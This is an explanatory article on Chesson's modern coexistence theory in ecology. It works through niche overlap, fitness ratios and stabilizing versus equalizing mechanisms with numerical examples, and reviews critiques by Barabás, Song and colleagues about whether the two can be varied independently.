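# Critiques and Reformulations of Chesson's Coexistence Theory

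## What does Chesson's theory say about when competitors coexist?

Chesson's coexistence theory, also called modern coexistence theory, is a mathematical account of when competing species can go on living in the same place. Peter Chesson, an ecologist at the University of Arizona, developed it with colleagues from the early 1980s onward. It has become one of the leading frameworks in community ecology, the study of how species that share a place affect one another.

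According to Chesson's theory, two competing species coexist when the difference in their ways of life (what they eat, when they grow, which enemies attack them) is large enough to offset the difference in their overall performance. Differences in way of life help species coexist because each species then limits its own growth more than it limits its competitors' growth. Differences in overall performance work against coexistence because the better performer tends to take over.

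The question of when competitors can coexist goes back at least to the 1930s, when the biologist Georgy Gause grew species of *Paramecium* and of yeast on shared food and fitted Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra's equations to the results (Simha et al., 2022). That work led to the competitive exclusion principle, usually stated as "no two species can occupy the same niche." Chesson (2013), in *Species Competition and Predation*, calls the principle problematic because people who state it often define the niche too vaguely for the claim to have content. The principle is also hard to reconcile with tropical forests, where many apparently similar species live side by side. A usable version would have to quantify how similar species can be and still coexist.

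### The two-species model

The equations Gause used are the Lotka–Volterra model. Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, write them for two species as

(1/N₁) dN₁/dt = r₁(1 − a₁₁N₁ − a₁₂N₂)

(1/N₂) dN₂/dt = r₂(1 − a₂₁N₁ − a₂₂N₂)

Here N₁ and N₂ are the abundances of the two species, and the left-hand side of each line is a per-capita growth rate, the growth of the population per individual. The intrinsic growth rate r₁ is the per-capita rate species 1 would have if nothing limited it, including its own members. The four numbers aᵢⱼ make up the interaction matrix. Each is the fraction of species i's intrinsic growth rate that one unit of species j removes, so a₁₁ and a₂₂ measure how strongly each species limits itself.

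As a running example, let both intrinsic growth rates be 1, let both species limit themselves with strength 1 (a₁₁ = a₂₂ = 1), and let a₁₂ = 0.8 and a₂₁ = 0.5. Alone, each species grows to an abundance of 1. When they grow together, each unit of species 2 reduces species 1's growth rate by 80% of its intrinsic value, while each unit of species 1 reduces species 2's by only 50%.

Will both persist? One could solve for the equilibrium and check whether it is stable. Chesson's approach is to ask whether each species could recover if it became very rare. Take species 1 away and let species 2 settle down alone. Its growth stops when 1 − a₂₂N₂ = 0, that is, at N₂ = 1/a₂₂. Now put back a handful of individuals of species 1, so few that they affect neither themselves nor species 2. Setting N₁ to zero and N₂ to 1/a₂₂ in the first equation gives the per-capita growth rate of the newcomers, and swapping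 the roles gives the matching rate for species 2:

R₁ = r₁(1 − a₁₂/a₂₂)

R₂ = r₂(1 − a₂₁/a₁₁)

A species' invasion growth rate is its per-capita growth rate when it is rare and the other species are at their long-run state. If every species has a positive invasion growth rate, each can recover from rarity, a condition called mutual invasibility. Mutual invasibility is enough for stable coexistence between two Lotka–Volterra competitors, but it is not a reliable test of coexistence among three or more species.

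R₁ is positive when a₁₂ < a₂₂, and R₂ is positive when a₂₁ < a₁₁. For both to be positive, each species must limit its own growth more than it limits the other's. The intrinsic growth rates don't appear in these conditions because they affect how fast the populations change but not the signs of R₁ and R₂.

Coexistence depends on how strongly each species acts on its rival compared with how strongly it acts on itself, so the overall strength of competition also doesn't matter. As Chesson points out, harsh conditions or heavy mortality need not help species coexist, because thinner populations can weaken competition without changing the ratio of competition between species to competition within them.

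In the example, R₁ = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and R₂ = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Both are positive, so the species coexist, and solving the two equations for zero growth gives equilibrium abundances of 0.33 for species 1 and 0.83 for species 2. Each species is less abundant than it would be alone, but their combined abundance, 1.17, is higher than either reaches alone. This is an instance of a general result. Carroll, Cardinale and Nisbet (2011), in *Niche and fitness differences relate the maintenance of diversity to ecosystem function*, note that when species coexist in a two-species model of this type, their yields, each measured relative to that species grown alone, must sum to more than 1.

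If only one of the two conditions fails, one species drives the other out from any starting mixture. If both fail, neither species can invade the other, and whichever establishes itself first excludes the other. Ecologists call this a priority effect.

### Niche overlap and the fitness ratio

The conditions so far concern two ratios, a₁₂/a₂₂ and a₂₁/a₁₁, and each must be below 1. Chesson's next step is to describe the same pair of ratios by two other numbers, their typical size and their lopsidedness. The typical size is the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which Chesson calls the niche overlap, ρ:

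ρ = √( a₁₂a₂₁ / (a₁₁a₂₂) )

The lopsidedness is the square root of one ratio divided by the other. Chesson calls it the fitness ratio:

κ₁/κ₂ = √( a₂₁a₂₂ / (a₁₂a₁₁) )

Multiplying and dividing these two expressions gives back the original ratios: a₁₂/a₂₂ equals ρ times κ₂/κ₁, and a₂₁/a₁₁ equals ρ times κ₁/κ₂. Species 1 can invade when the former is below 1, which rearranges to κ₁/κ₂ > ρ. Species 2 can invade when the latter is below 1, which rearranges to κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ. Putting the two together:

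ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

The theory's best-known result is that two species coexist when their fitness ratio lies between their niche overlap, ρ, and its reciprocal. The niche difference is 1 − ρ, and the larger it is, the wider the range of fitness ratios at which the two species can coexist.

When ρ = 1, the species affect each other, on average, as strongly as they affect themselves. The range that allows coexistence then shrinks to nothing, and the species with the higher κ wins. κ measures fitness in the sense that it ranks species by who would win if their niches were identical. When ρ is below 1, the weaker species has some protection from exclusion. Chesson (2011), in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, gives an example with an overlap of 2/3, where a species needs a fitness advantage of more than 3/2 to exclude its competitor. With an overlap of 1/2, it needs an advantage of more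 than 2.

In the running example, ρ = √0.4 = 0.63 and κ₁/κ₂ = √0.625 = 0.79. The species coexist because 0.79 falls within the allowed range of 0.63 to 1.58. Species 2 is the stronger competitor by a factor of about 1.26 (the reciprocal of 0.79), and it would need a factor above 1.58 to exclude species 1.

The inequality holds exactly when both invasion growth rates are positive, so R₁ and R₂ are enough to determine whether the theory predicts coexistence. Any benefit of rewriting the condition in terms of ρ and κ is in interpretation. For this, Chesson uses a more detailed model by the ecologist Robert MacArthur, in which consumer species eat a set of shared resources. When the resources respond quickly compared with the consumers, MacArthur's model reduces to the Lotka–Volterra equations, and ρ and κ have a biological meaning. The overlap ρ compares the two species' patterns of consumption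 across the resources. It equals 1 when both use the same resources in the same proportions, even if one eats more of everything. The fitness κ is the most a species could harvest with its resources at full stock, minus what it needs to maintain itself, all divided by how sensitive its growth is to changes in resource supply.

A limiting factor is anything that affects a population's growth and is itself changed by population sizes. Resources are one kind, and predators are another. Two prey species that eat different foods can still harm each other by feeding the same predator, an effect ecologists call apparent competition. Chesson's overlap, ρ, includes this effect, so two species can have separate diets and a high ρ.

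Notation and vocabulary both cause some confusion. Many authors let aᵢⱼ stand for the absolute loss of growth instead of the fraction lost. In that form, given in *Chesson's coexistence theory* (Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump 2018), the formula for ρ stays the same, but the fitness ratio is multiplied by r₁/r₂. (The two forms agree in the example, where both intrinsic growth rates are 1.) The word "fitness" is also awkward because it means a long-term growth rate in evolutionary biology, so Barabás and colleagues prefer "competitive advantage". Chesson's term remains in common use, and κ here always means competitive strength with niche differences set aside.

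### Stabilizing and equalizing mechanisms

The inequality gives two ways for a pair of species to move towards coexistence. Chesson calls anything that lowers ρ a stabilizing mechanism, and it widens the allowed range of fitness ratios. What he calls an equalizing mechanism brings the fitness ratio closer to 1, the middle of that range. The table shows both in the running example, with r₁, r₂, a₁₁ and a₂₂ fixed at 1 and only the effects between species changing.

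| Case | a₁₂ | a₂₁ | R₁ | R₂ | ρ | κ₁/κ₂ | Allowed range | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.63–1.58 | Both persist |
| Less overlap | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.32–3.16 | Both persist |
| Equal fitness | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.63–1.58 | Both persist |
| Wider fitness gap | 1.20 | 0.33 | −0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.63–1.58 | Species 2 excludes species 1 |
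| Strong mutual harm | 1.20 | 1.50 | −0.20 | −0.50 | 1.34 | 1.12 | None | Priority effect |

Halving both cross-effects is purely stabilizing. The fitness ratio stays at 0.79, the range of ratios that allows coexistence widens, and both species invade faster. Making the cross-effects equal is purely equalizing. It raises species 1's invasion growth rate (R₁) from 0.20 to 0.37 and lowers species 2's (R₂) from 0.50 to 0.37. When the species have equal fitness and intrinsic growth rates of 1, both invasion growth rates equal 1 − ρ, so coexistence depends only on the niche difference.

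This also shows why equalizing alone cannot produce stable coexistence. If ρ = 1 and the fitnesses match perfectly, both invasion growth rates are zero. Neither species tends to recover from rarity, and their relative abundances drift at random until one dies out. The neutral theory of biodiversity, associated above all with the ecologist Stephen Hubbell, starts from this extreme. In this theory, the species in a diverse community are ecologically equivalent, and diversity lasts because extinction is slow and new species keep arriving.

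Predators are a good test of the distinction because intuitions about them are often wrong. If a predator kills mainly the stronger of two competitors, and its own numbers do not respond to how much prey it finds, Chesson classes its effect as purely equalizing. It lowers the dominant species' κ, which may bring the pair into the range that allows coexistence, provided that something else, such as a difference in diet, already keeps ρ below 1. A predator that attacks both prey alike and multiplies when prey are plentiful adds equally to the limits each species places on itself and on the other, which raises ρ and makes coexistence harder.

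The same logic applies to models other than Lotka–Volterra, with different formulas. In *A niche for neutrality*, Adler, HilleRisLambers and Levine (2007) model annual plants, each species with a fecundity λ. A species persists if it multiplies by more than 1 per year when rare. They set competition between species at 0.55 of competition within species. With fecundities of 8.1 and 11.9, the weaker plant multiplies by about 1.16 a year when rare, so both persist. With fecundities of 7.2 and 12.8, it multiplies by only about 0.96 and slowly disappears, even though the niche difference is the same. Adler and colleagues also explain that, in the field, stabilization should make a species' per-capita growth rate fall as its share of the community rises, with a steeper fall meaning stronger stabilization.

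Stabilizing and equalizing describe effects, and a single biological change can have both. Chesson made this point in a 2016 email interview with Hari Sridhar and added that readers often miss it. Many ecologists have drawn niche overlap and fitness ratio as perpendicular axes, as if either could change while the other stayed fixed. Song and colleagues reject this assumption for almost all realistic cases.

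### The version for many species

The inequality only works for pairs. For larger communities Chesson has a separate set of definitions, which start from the invasion growth rates themselves. Remove each species in turn, let the others settle, and compute the invasion growth rate Rᵢ of the missing one. Species differ in how sharply their growth drops when competition increases by one unit, so divide each Rᵢ by that sensitivity, φᵢ, to put them on a common scale. Stabilization, A, is the mean of these scaled rates over all S species:

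A = (1/S)(R₁/φ₁ + R₂/φ₂ + … + R_S/φ_S)

Each species' fitness difference is its scaled invasion growth rate, Rᵢ/φᵢ, minus the mean, A. Every species can therefore invade when A exceeds the largest fitness disadvantage.

With both sensitivities set to 1, the running example gives A = (0.2 + 0.5)/2 = 0.35. The departures are −0.15 for species 1 and +0.15 for species 2. Since 0.35 − 0.15 is positive, species 1 can invade, as before. A must be positive for every species to be able to invade, but a positive A does not guarantee that they all can. Barabás and colleagues give an example of two species with scaled rates of 3 and −1, where the mean is 1 but the second species cannot invade.

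A is useful mainly for sorting mechanisms. If a feature of the environment changes the departures a lot but barely changes A, it affects which species wins and does little for coexistence. Song and colleagues cite a study by Simon Stump and Chesson that reached this conclusion about a trade-off in which better competitors suffer more from predators.

The two-species formulas are not the many-species formulas with S = 2, although both use the same terms. In the example, 1 − ρ is 0.37 and A is 0.35, which are close in value but are different quantities. The difference is clearer for fitness. With two species, the departures always have equal size and opposite sign, so their ratio is always −1, whereas κ₁/κ₂ can never be negative. Song and colleagues use this to prove that no choice of sensitivities makes both pairs of definitions agree. Both sets of formulas give the same answer about whether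 two species coexist, but they give different values for stabilization and fitness difference.

### Where the theory came from and why it spread

The inequality is older than Chesson's work. Carroll and colleagues point out that MacArthur and Richard Levins in 1967, Robert May in 1974 and Chesson in 1990 each published a nearly identical figure, with a region of coexistence bounded by niche overlap on one side and competitive dominance on the other. The earlier authors derived it by assuming that species are evenly spaced along a niche axis and have bell-shaped patterns of resource use. In *MacArthur's consumer-resource model*, Chesson (1990) showed that the conditions can be stated simply without such symmetry.

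In a parallel line of work on fluctuating environments, Chesson and Robert Warner described the storage effect in 1981. Species do best at different times, so a rare species meets little competition in its good years, and its long-lived adults or dormant seeds carry the gains through bad ones. Chesson's 1994 paper, *Multispecies competition in variable environments*, developed this into a general method for splitting an invasion growth rate into the contributions of separate mechanisms, including the storage effect. The University of Arizona's *The Storage Effect* describes that mechanism in more detail.

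The review that made the theory famous was *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000), in which Chesson brought the two lines together under the headings "stabilizing" and "equalizing". He told Sridhar that he proposed it to the journal three years running before the editors accepted, then wrote it in about two weeks. He had hoped it would have an impact but did not expect the stabilizing–equalizing distinction to have "such a life of its own". In the 2000 review, stabilization was still a property of each individual species. A 2003 paper on recruitment fluctuations (the uneven arrival of young from year to year) introduced the community-wide average A.

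Most ecologists never adopted that revision. In 2018, Barabás and colleagues counted more than 2,200 citations of the 2000 review and about 50 of the 2003 paper. They also found that people most often use the two-species Lotka–Volterra method, including in articles that cite the 2000 review as their source for the concepts.

Timing probably helped Chesson's framework become the default. In the early 2000s, ecologists were arguing over whether niches or neutral processes explain diversity, and the statistical patterns they were fitting could not settle the dispute because both kinds of model produced similar patterns. Adler and colleagues used Chesson's framework to restate the dispute as a question of degree. Real communities might combine strong stabilization with large fitness differences, or weak stabilization with small ones, and ecologists could measure which.

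The method is also convenient. An invasion growth rate is a single long-run average, so ecologists can compute it for a fluctuating population without first working out the full range of states the community passes through. The two-species version requires only competition coefficients, which ecologists can estimate by growing species alone and in pairs. *The Invasion Criterion* (2019) finds new theory based on the invasion test in fields from evolutionary dynamics to global change, but also reports that ecologists still underuse the available methods for testing the criterion directly.

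Barabás and colleagues review two studies that measured niche overlap and fitness ratios. Chengjin Chu and Peter Adler used maps of individual plants, kept for between 13 and 40 years, from five grassland systems in western North America. They found an average niche overlap of 0.29 and an average fitness ratio of 1.5. An overlap of 0.29 would allow a ratio of up to about 3.4, so the average is well within the limit for coexistence, although the inequality applies to each pair and averages can hide exceptions. Anita Narwani and colleagues grew freshwater algae together in laboratory vessels. Overlap was much higher, from 0.65 to 1.1, but the fitness ratio stayed below 1.3 for all but one outlier. About half of the algae should coexist by the two-species test, mostly because their fitnesses are so similar.

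## Can niche differences and fitness differences be changed independently?

In the Lotka–Volterra model, niche overlap and the fitness ratio can be changed independently. Halving both interspecific competition coefficients lowers the niche overlap ρ without changing the fitness ratio κ₁/κ₂. Doubling one and halving the other changes the fitness ratio but not the overlap. In a real bird, however, the coefficients depend on traits such as beak depth, and a different beak would usually alter several of them together.

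The main objection to Chesson's theory is that almost any biological change alters both niche differences and fitness differences, in directions that depend on the details, so the split into stabilizing and equalizing mechanisms can't be used to identify what causes coexistence. Barabás and colleagues made this objection in 2018 against the many-species version of the theory, and Song and colleagues made it a year later against the two-species version (György Barabás is an author of both papers). The premise that both differences change holds for most changes in the organisms themselves. It is weaker for changes in their surroundings, and much depends on what "independent" means.

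### Where consumption rates enter

Testing the objection takes a model of what the organisms actually do. Song and colleagues use MacArthur's consumer-resource model, the same one Chesson used to give ρ and κ a biological meaning. Species i eats resource k at a rate cᵢₖ. A unit of resource k is worth vₖ in growth, and species i dies off at a rate mᵢ. If Rₖ is the amount of the resource available, then

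(1/Nᵢ) dNᵢ/dt = Σₖ cᵢₖvₖRₖ − mᵢ

Suppose the resources respond much faster than the consumers do. The amount available is then always the full stock R⁰ₖ (what there would be with no consumers around) minus what the consumers hold down:

Rₖ = R⁰ₖ − Σⱼ cⱼₖNⱼ

Putting the second equation into the first and collecting terms gives

(1/Nᵢ) dNᵢ/dt = (Σₖ cᵢₖvₖR⁰ₖ − mᵢ) − Σⱼ (Σₖ cᵢₖcⱼₖvₖ) Nⱼ

This is the Lotka–Volterra model again. The first bracket is the intrinsic growth rate rᵢ. The second bracket, call it bᵢⱼ, is the absolute loss of growth that one unit of species j causes in species i, and dividing it by rᵢ gives the familiar aᵢⱼ. Each resource contributes the product of the two species' consumption rates, so bᵢⱼ is large when both eat a lot of the same things. Substituting into the formulas for overlap and fitness gives

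ρ = b₁₂ / √(b₁₁b₂₂)

κ₁/κ₂ = (r₁/r₂) × √(b₂₂/b₁₁)

Mortality and the full stocks appear only in r₁ and r₂, so they affect the fitness ratio but not the overlap. The consumption rates appear in every b, so they affect the overlap. They also affect the fitness ratio, through both the r's and the b's.

In a small example, two species eat the same two resources. Each resource is worth 1 per unit to both species and has a carrying capacity of 10. Species 1 eats the first resource at rate 2 and the second at rate 1, and species 2 has these rates reversed. Both species have a mortality of 10.

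| Change from the starting point | ρ | κ₁/κ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Species 1's mortality rises to 13 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Full stock of resource 1 rises to 12 | 0.80 | 1.09 |
| Species 1 eats 20% more of both resources | 0.80 | 1.08 |
| Species 1 specializes, eating at rates 2.5 and 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.88 |

The fourth row is a mild exception to the rule about consumption rates, because eating proportionally more of everything doesn't change the overlap. The last row is the case the critics have in mind. Species 1 still has a total consumption rate of 3 and an intrinsic growth rate of 20, but its concentrated diet makes its members compete harder with one another (b₁₁ rises from 5 to 6.5), which lowers its κ by 12%. Most ecologists would classify specialization as "stabilizing", but here it also puts the specialist at a fitness disadvantage.

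The two effects are linked partly because MacArthur's model uses the same rate, cᵢₖ, for both what species i gains from a resource and how much of it species i takes from other species. *Linking modern coexistence theory and contemporary niche theory* (2017), by Letten, Ke and Fukami, separates these in a more general consumer-resource model. In that model, changing the ratio in which resources are supplied is equalizing, and changing how much the species' impacts on the resources overlap is stabilizing. Changing how much their requirements overlap can do both, though it doesn't alter whether the species coexist. So some ecological changes affect only one term, at least in a model where impacts and requirements can vary separately.

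### Species along a resource spectrum

The tangle is easier to see when the resources lie along a line, like seeds sorted by size. Suppose each species eats most at its niche centre μ and less on either side, following a bell curve of width σ. Let the full stock follow a bell curve too, with its peak at 0 and a width of ω, so that medium seeds are common and extreme ones are scarce. Song and colleagues set every vₖ to 1 and mortality to zero, and the formulas shrink to

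ρ = exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / 4σ²)

κ₁/κ₂ = exp(−(μ₁² − μ₂²) / 2(σ² + ω²))

The overlap depends on the distance between the two niche centres relative to the width of the diets, and the fitness ratio depends on which species is closer to the peak of supply. The width of the resource spectrum, ω, appears in only one of the two formulas. The other parameters appear in both, so a species that shifts its niche centre changes both the overlap and the fitness ratio.

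In the table below, σ = 1 and ω = 2, species 1 is fixed at μ₁ = 0.5, and the position of species 2 varies. In every row except the first, species 1 is closer to the peak and so has the higher κ. Species 2 survives if κ₁/κ₂ is less than 1/ρ. The fifth column is species 2's invasion growth rate as a share of its intrinsic growth rate.

| μ₂ | Gap | κ₁/κ₂ | 1/ρ | R₂/r₂ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
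| 0.5 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | Neutral drift |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.011 | 1.003 | −0.9% | Species 1 excludes species 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.024 | 1.010 | −1.4% | Species 1 excludes species 2 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.078 | 1.064 | −1.3% | Species 1 excludes species 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.221 | 1.284 | +4.9% | Both persist |
| 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.822 | 2.718 | +33% | Both persist |

At first, species 2 does worse as it becomes more different from its competitor. The overlap between them falls at every step, but species 2 also moves away from the food, and for small moves the loss of food has the larger effect. Species 2 does worst at about μ₂ = 0.83 and only recovers after that.

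The exact condition for both to persist comes from putting the two formulas into Chesson's inequality and taking logarithms:

|μ₁ − μ₂| > 2σ²|μ₁ + μ₂| / (σ² + ω²)

In the example, the species can coexist only if species 2 sits above 1.17 or below 0.21. Below 0.21, it is nearer the peak than species 1 and is the stronger competitor. Anywhere between those values, except at exactly 0.5, one species excludes the other. Song and colleagues give a simpler bound, with 4|μ₁| in place of 2|μ₁ + μ₂|, which is accurate when the species are very similar. Here it would give a minimum gap of 0.40 in both directions, whereas the exact gaps are 0.67 away from the peak and 0.29 towards it. The approximation correctly implies that a minimum exists, but it estimates the size poorly unless the minimum is small.

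### Why a small trait difference is not enough

The same thing happens in far more models than this one, and the reason is a fact about curves. Start with two identical species and change one trait of one of them by a small amount δ. Its fitness will generally go up or down in proportion to the change, because nothing about the old trait value was special as far as fitness is concerned:

κ₁/κ₂ ≈ 1 + pδ

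Overlap behaves differently. Identical species overlap completely, so ρ starts at its maximum, and a smooth curve is flat at the top. The first small step away from a maximum costs almost nothing, and the loss grows with the square of the step:

ρ ≈ 1 − qδ²

The species coexist when the fitness ratio lies between ρ and 1/ρ, which now requires pδ < qδ² (taking p as positive), or δ > p/q. Below that gap, the niche difference is too small to offset the fitness difference, because δ² shrinks faster than δ as the gap narrows. In the table, doubling the gap from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly doubles the fitness advantage, from 1.1% to 2.4%. It quadruples the advantage that the niche difference can offset, from 0.25% to 1%, but this is still too small for coexistence.

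Barabás and colleagues had already derived the equivalent result for the many-species quantities, stabilization A and the fitness differences. They assume a community that settles to an equilibrium and two species that differ by δ in a single trait. They also assume that the strength of competition depends only on that difference and falls off smoothly as it grows. Stabilization is then proportional to δ² and the fitness differences are proportional to δ. Growth can otherwise depend on traits and abundances in any way, so the result isn't specific to MacArthur's equations.

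Limiting similarity, the idea that competitors must differ by some minimum amount to coexist, goes back to MacArthur and Levins in 1967. Chesson's framework had seemed to remove the need for such a minimum. If similar species have similar fitness, the argument went, they need only slight stabilization, which a slight niche difference will provide. Barabás and colleagues trace this argument to *A niche for neutrality*, the 2007 paper that restated the dispute between niche and neutral theory as a question of degree. The standard diagram, with ρ on one axis and the fitness ratio on the other, makes this argument look convincing. The neutral point touches the tip of the region where species coexist, so it seems that a community could move gradually from one to the other.

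Species with identical traits drift neutrally. When traits differ slightly, one species excludes the other, and stable coexistence begins only at larger differences. Song and colleagues conclude that the claimed continuum between neutral and niche coexistence breaks down under almost any biologically relevant circumstance.

The width of the band depends on p, the rate at which fitness changes with the trait, and p can be tiny near a peak in resource supply. In the example, species at 0 and 0.2 coexist because their fitness ratio of 1.004 is below the limit of 1.010, although the same gap of 0.2 was too small at 0.5. The exact bound vanishes when the two niche centres lie at equal distances on either side of the peak. Barabás and colleagues regard equal growth rates as exceptional, since two species have no reason to match precisely. This is fair for exact equality, but the example shows that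 near-equality is enough, and pairs that straddle a peak closely enough can be very similar and still coexist.

The argument also assumes that competition declines smoothly from its peak at δ = 0. If the peak were sharp, overlap would drop in proportion to δ, and very similar species could coexist. Both papers treat a sharp peak as biologically unrealistic.

Population size matters more in practice. Song and colleagues note that when a selective advantage is smaller than one divided by the community's effective size (roughly, the number of individuals that matter for chance effects), the dynamics are practically indistinguishable from neutral ones. By that rule, a 1% advantage has no detectable effect in a community with an effective size below about 100. Nearly equal species in a small community can therefore behave neutrally without being identical, which makes the continuum easier to defend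 in this sense. Even in large communities, losing species decline slowly. At μ₂ = 0.7, the rare species shrinks at only 1.4% of the rate at which it could grow unhindered.

Species that differ in several traits can still have high overlap and nearly equal fitness when their advantages and disadvantages happen to cancel out. But the δ argument does rule out the explanation that such pairs coexist simply because they are so alike.

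### What A and the fitness differences can't show

Barabás and colleagues also reject several common readings of the theory. One is that A alone shows how secure coexistence is. A is an average, so it can be high even when one species can't invade.

The problem goes deeper than a misleading average. Chesson (2018), in *Updates on mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity*, gives formulas for converting between the two versions of the theory, which Song and colleagues reproduce:

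A = (1 − ρ)(κ₁ + κ₂) / 2

f₁ = (1 + ρ)(κ₁ − κ₂) / 2

Here f₁ is species 1's fitness difference, and f₂ is the same with the sign reversed. Suppose ρ stays at 0.5 and κ₂ at 1 while κ₁ increases. At κ₁ = 1, A is 0.5 and both species have a scaled invasion rate of 0.5. At κ₁ = 1.4, A rises to 0.6, but species 2's rate falls to 0.3. At κ₁ = 2.2, A is 0.8 and species 2's rate is −0.1, so species 1 excludes it. A, the "stabilization" term, increased only because species 1's invasion rate rose, while niche overlap stayed the same. So A and the fitness differences aren't independent even when ρ and κ are.

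A species' fitness difference depends on its competitor, so fitness is not a fixed property like body mass, although another reading treats it as one. In a community that works like rock-paper-scissors, the rock species has a positive fitness difference against scissors and a negative one against paper, so the species cannot be ranked without knowing which ones are competing. R*, the lowest level of a resource at which a species can maintain itself, is somewhat like a fixed property and can be measured for each species alone. However, fitness differences match a comparison of R* values only under strict assumptions.

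An appendix by Barabás and colleagues gives an example in which the fitness difference depends on the choice of baseline. Two species compete for two resources. Each takes up its favourite at rate 1 and the other at rate 0.1, and both have the same mortality, so they are mirror images of each other. Computing A with several limiting factors requires choosing one as the baseline and treating the rest as a source of stabilization. With resource 1 as the baseline, species 1 has a fitness difference of +1.575. With resource 2 as the baseline, species 2 has that advantage instead. A is 2.475 and the species coexist in both cases. Barabás and colleagues don't consider this a defect. Coexisting species have the same long-run growth rate, zero, and asking which is superior only makes sense once whatever lets them coexist has been removed.

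The two-species κ fares better. In MacArthur's model κ₁ equals r₁/√b₁₁, which depends on species 1's consumption and mortality and on the supply of resources, but not on the competitor. It therefore still varies with the environment. If two species sit at 0.5 and 1.5 on the resource axis and supply peaks at 0, the fitness ratio is 1.22 in favour of the first. If the peak moves to 2, the second species has the same advantage.

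The last of these readings is that A measures how large a range of conditions allows coexistence. Yuan and Chesson (2015) state that A determines the size of the coexistence region if the fitness differences can vary independently of A. That condition holds in their two-species lottery model, in which young compete at random for vacated space and fecundity affects only the fitness differences. They note that this property is specific to fecundity in that model and disappears with three or more species. Outside such cases, changing the parameters also changes A, so A can't serve as a fixed measure of that range.

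Barabás and colleagues treat A and the fitness differences only as summary statistics. They compare them to a country's gross domestic product and its Gini coefficient, which summarize how much wealth there is and how unequally people share it. A population growth rate calculated from birth and death rates can be checked by counting the population a year later, but A has no such check, because it can only be calculated from the invasion growth rates that define it. So saying that coexistence requires enough stabilization to overcome every fitness disadvantage is the same as saying that every species can invade. Someone worried about extinctions might do better to look at the lowest invasion growth rate directly.

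### What Chesson means by "independent"

In the supplement to his 2018 paper, Chesson defends "the principle that the ρ's and κ's can be varied independently", meaning that it should be possible to change either one while holding the other constant. This is narrower than the claim that ρ and κ depend on separate sets of parameters, which he has not made. Song and colleagues count him among those who acknowledged early on that the two probably share some parameters.

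Niche differences and fitness differences can be changed independently even though they share parameters. Similarly, the area and perimeter of a rectangle both depend on its width and height, but the perimeter can be increased while the area stays fixed by lengthening one side and shortening the other. The bell-curve formulas work in much the same way. Suppose two species are initially at 0.5 and 1.5, with σ = 1 and ω = 2, so that ρ is 0.78 and the fitness ratio is 1.22.

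| Change | ρ | κ₁/κ₂ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource spectrum narrows from ω = 2 to ω = 1 | 0.78 | 1.65 | Species 1 excludes species 2 |
| Both niche centres move 0.5 towards the peak | 0.78 | 1.11 | Both persist |
| σ² falls from 1 to 0.5 while ω² rises from 4 to 4.5 | 0.61 | 1.22 | Both persist |
| Niche centres move to 0 and 1.41 | 0.61 | 1.22 | Both persist |

The two niche centres can be chosen to produce any overlap below 1 together with any fitness ratio. The gap between the centres sets ρ, and moving both centres together along the spectrum then sets κ₁/κ₂. Chesson's principle therefore holds in this model as a claim about what is mathematically possible.

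Song and colleagues use nearly the same definition of independence but emphasise how rarely it should occur in nature. They work out all the conditions under which one term changes alone, of which the four rows above are examples. They argue that these conditions are too special to be met often, particularly since real environments change many parameters at once. They also link the two niche centres by simple linear rules, as a shared environment or a common ancestry might. On the diagram of overlap against fitness ratio, one rule gives a steadily falling curve, another a line with a sharp corner, and a third a lopsided arc. Along some of these, a growing niche difference leads to coexistence, and along others it leads away from it. Field studies that find only a weak correlation between ρ and κ don't establish that the two are independent, because strong dependence in opposite directions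 can cancel out.

The disagreement is then mostly about which changes are common, and some of the four rows are more contrived than others. The first is quite ordinary, since a drought can narrow the range of available seeds without altering the birds' beaks, at least for a while. Likewise, a frost, or a predator whose numbers don't depend on this prey, can raise the mortality of one species without changing diets. Equalizing changes of this kind come from the environment and can be pure, or nearly so. The third row is more contrived because it requires diets to narrow while the food supply broadens by exactly the offsetting amount.

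Barabás and colleagues found the same asymmetry in the many-species version. They can imagine a parameter that changes the fitness differences but not A. It is much harder to imagine one that changes A alone, because it would have to raise every species' scaled invasion rate by the same amount. Purely equalizing changes therefore exist in nature, but purely stabilizing ones are rare outside models like Letten, Ke and Fukami's, where a species' impacts can change while its requirements stay the same.

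Chesson had earlier made a stronger claim in *Species Competition and Predation*, where he wrote that niche overlap "is independent of how well the species are adapted to the environment". Song and colleagues object that species adapt through their niche centre and niche width, and both are in the formula for ρ. Their objection holds if Chesson's sentence is about organisms, because a species that evolves towards the peak of supply becomes fitter and changes its overlap with its neighbours at the same time. If the sentence is only about the two numbers, it reduces to the 2018 principle and still holds.

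The debate continued in print on fairly friendly terms. Song and colleagues thanked Chesson for his input on their manuscript. Chesson answered Barabás and colleagues with a Comment in *Ecology* in November 2020, and thanked Barabás, among others, for remarks on earlier versions. Barabás and D'Andrea published a Reply in the same issue. Chesson had already acknowledged some of the theory's limits in the abstract of his 2018 paper, which lists general multispecies settings and interactions beyond competition as major challenges.

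### Effects or causes

The objection weakens claims about causes, but the coexistence condition still holds. For two Lotka–Volterra competitors, ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ is exact whatever produced the interaction coefficients, and an ecologist who has measured all four can still use it to predict the outcome. The problem with causal claims shows up in the bell-curve example, where moving species 2 from 0.7 to 1.5 turned exclusion into coexistence. The overlap fell from 0.99 to 0.78, which favored coexistence, and the fitness ratio rose from 1.02 to 1.22, which worked against it. It's accurate to say that stabilization outweighed the larger fitness difference, but both changes happened because species 2 started eating different food. Song and colleagues therefore propose treating stabilization and equalization as aggregated effects. On their account, the cause is whatever allowed the two species to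 be limited more independently of each other, and the larger niche difference is how that shows up in the coefficients.

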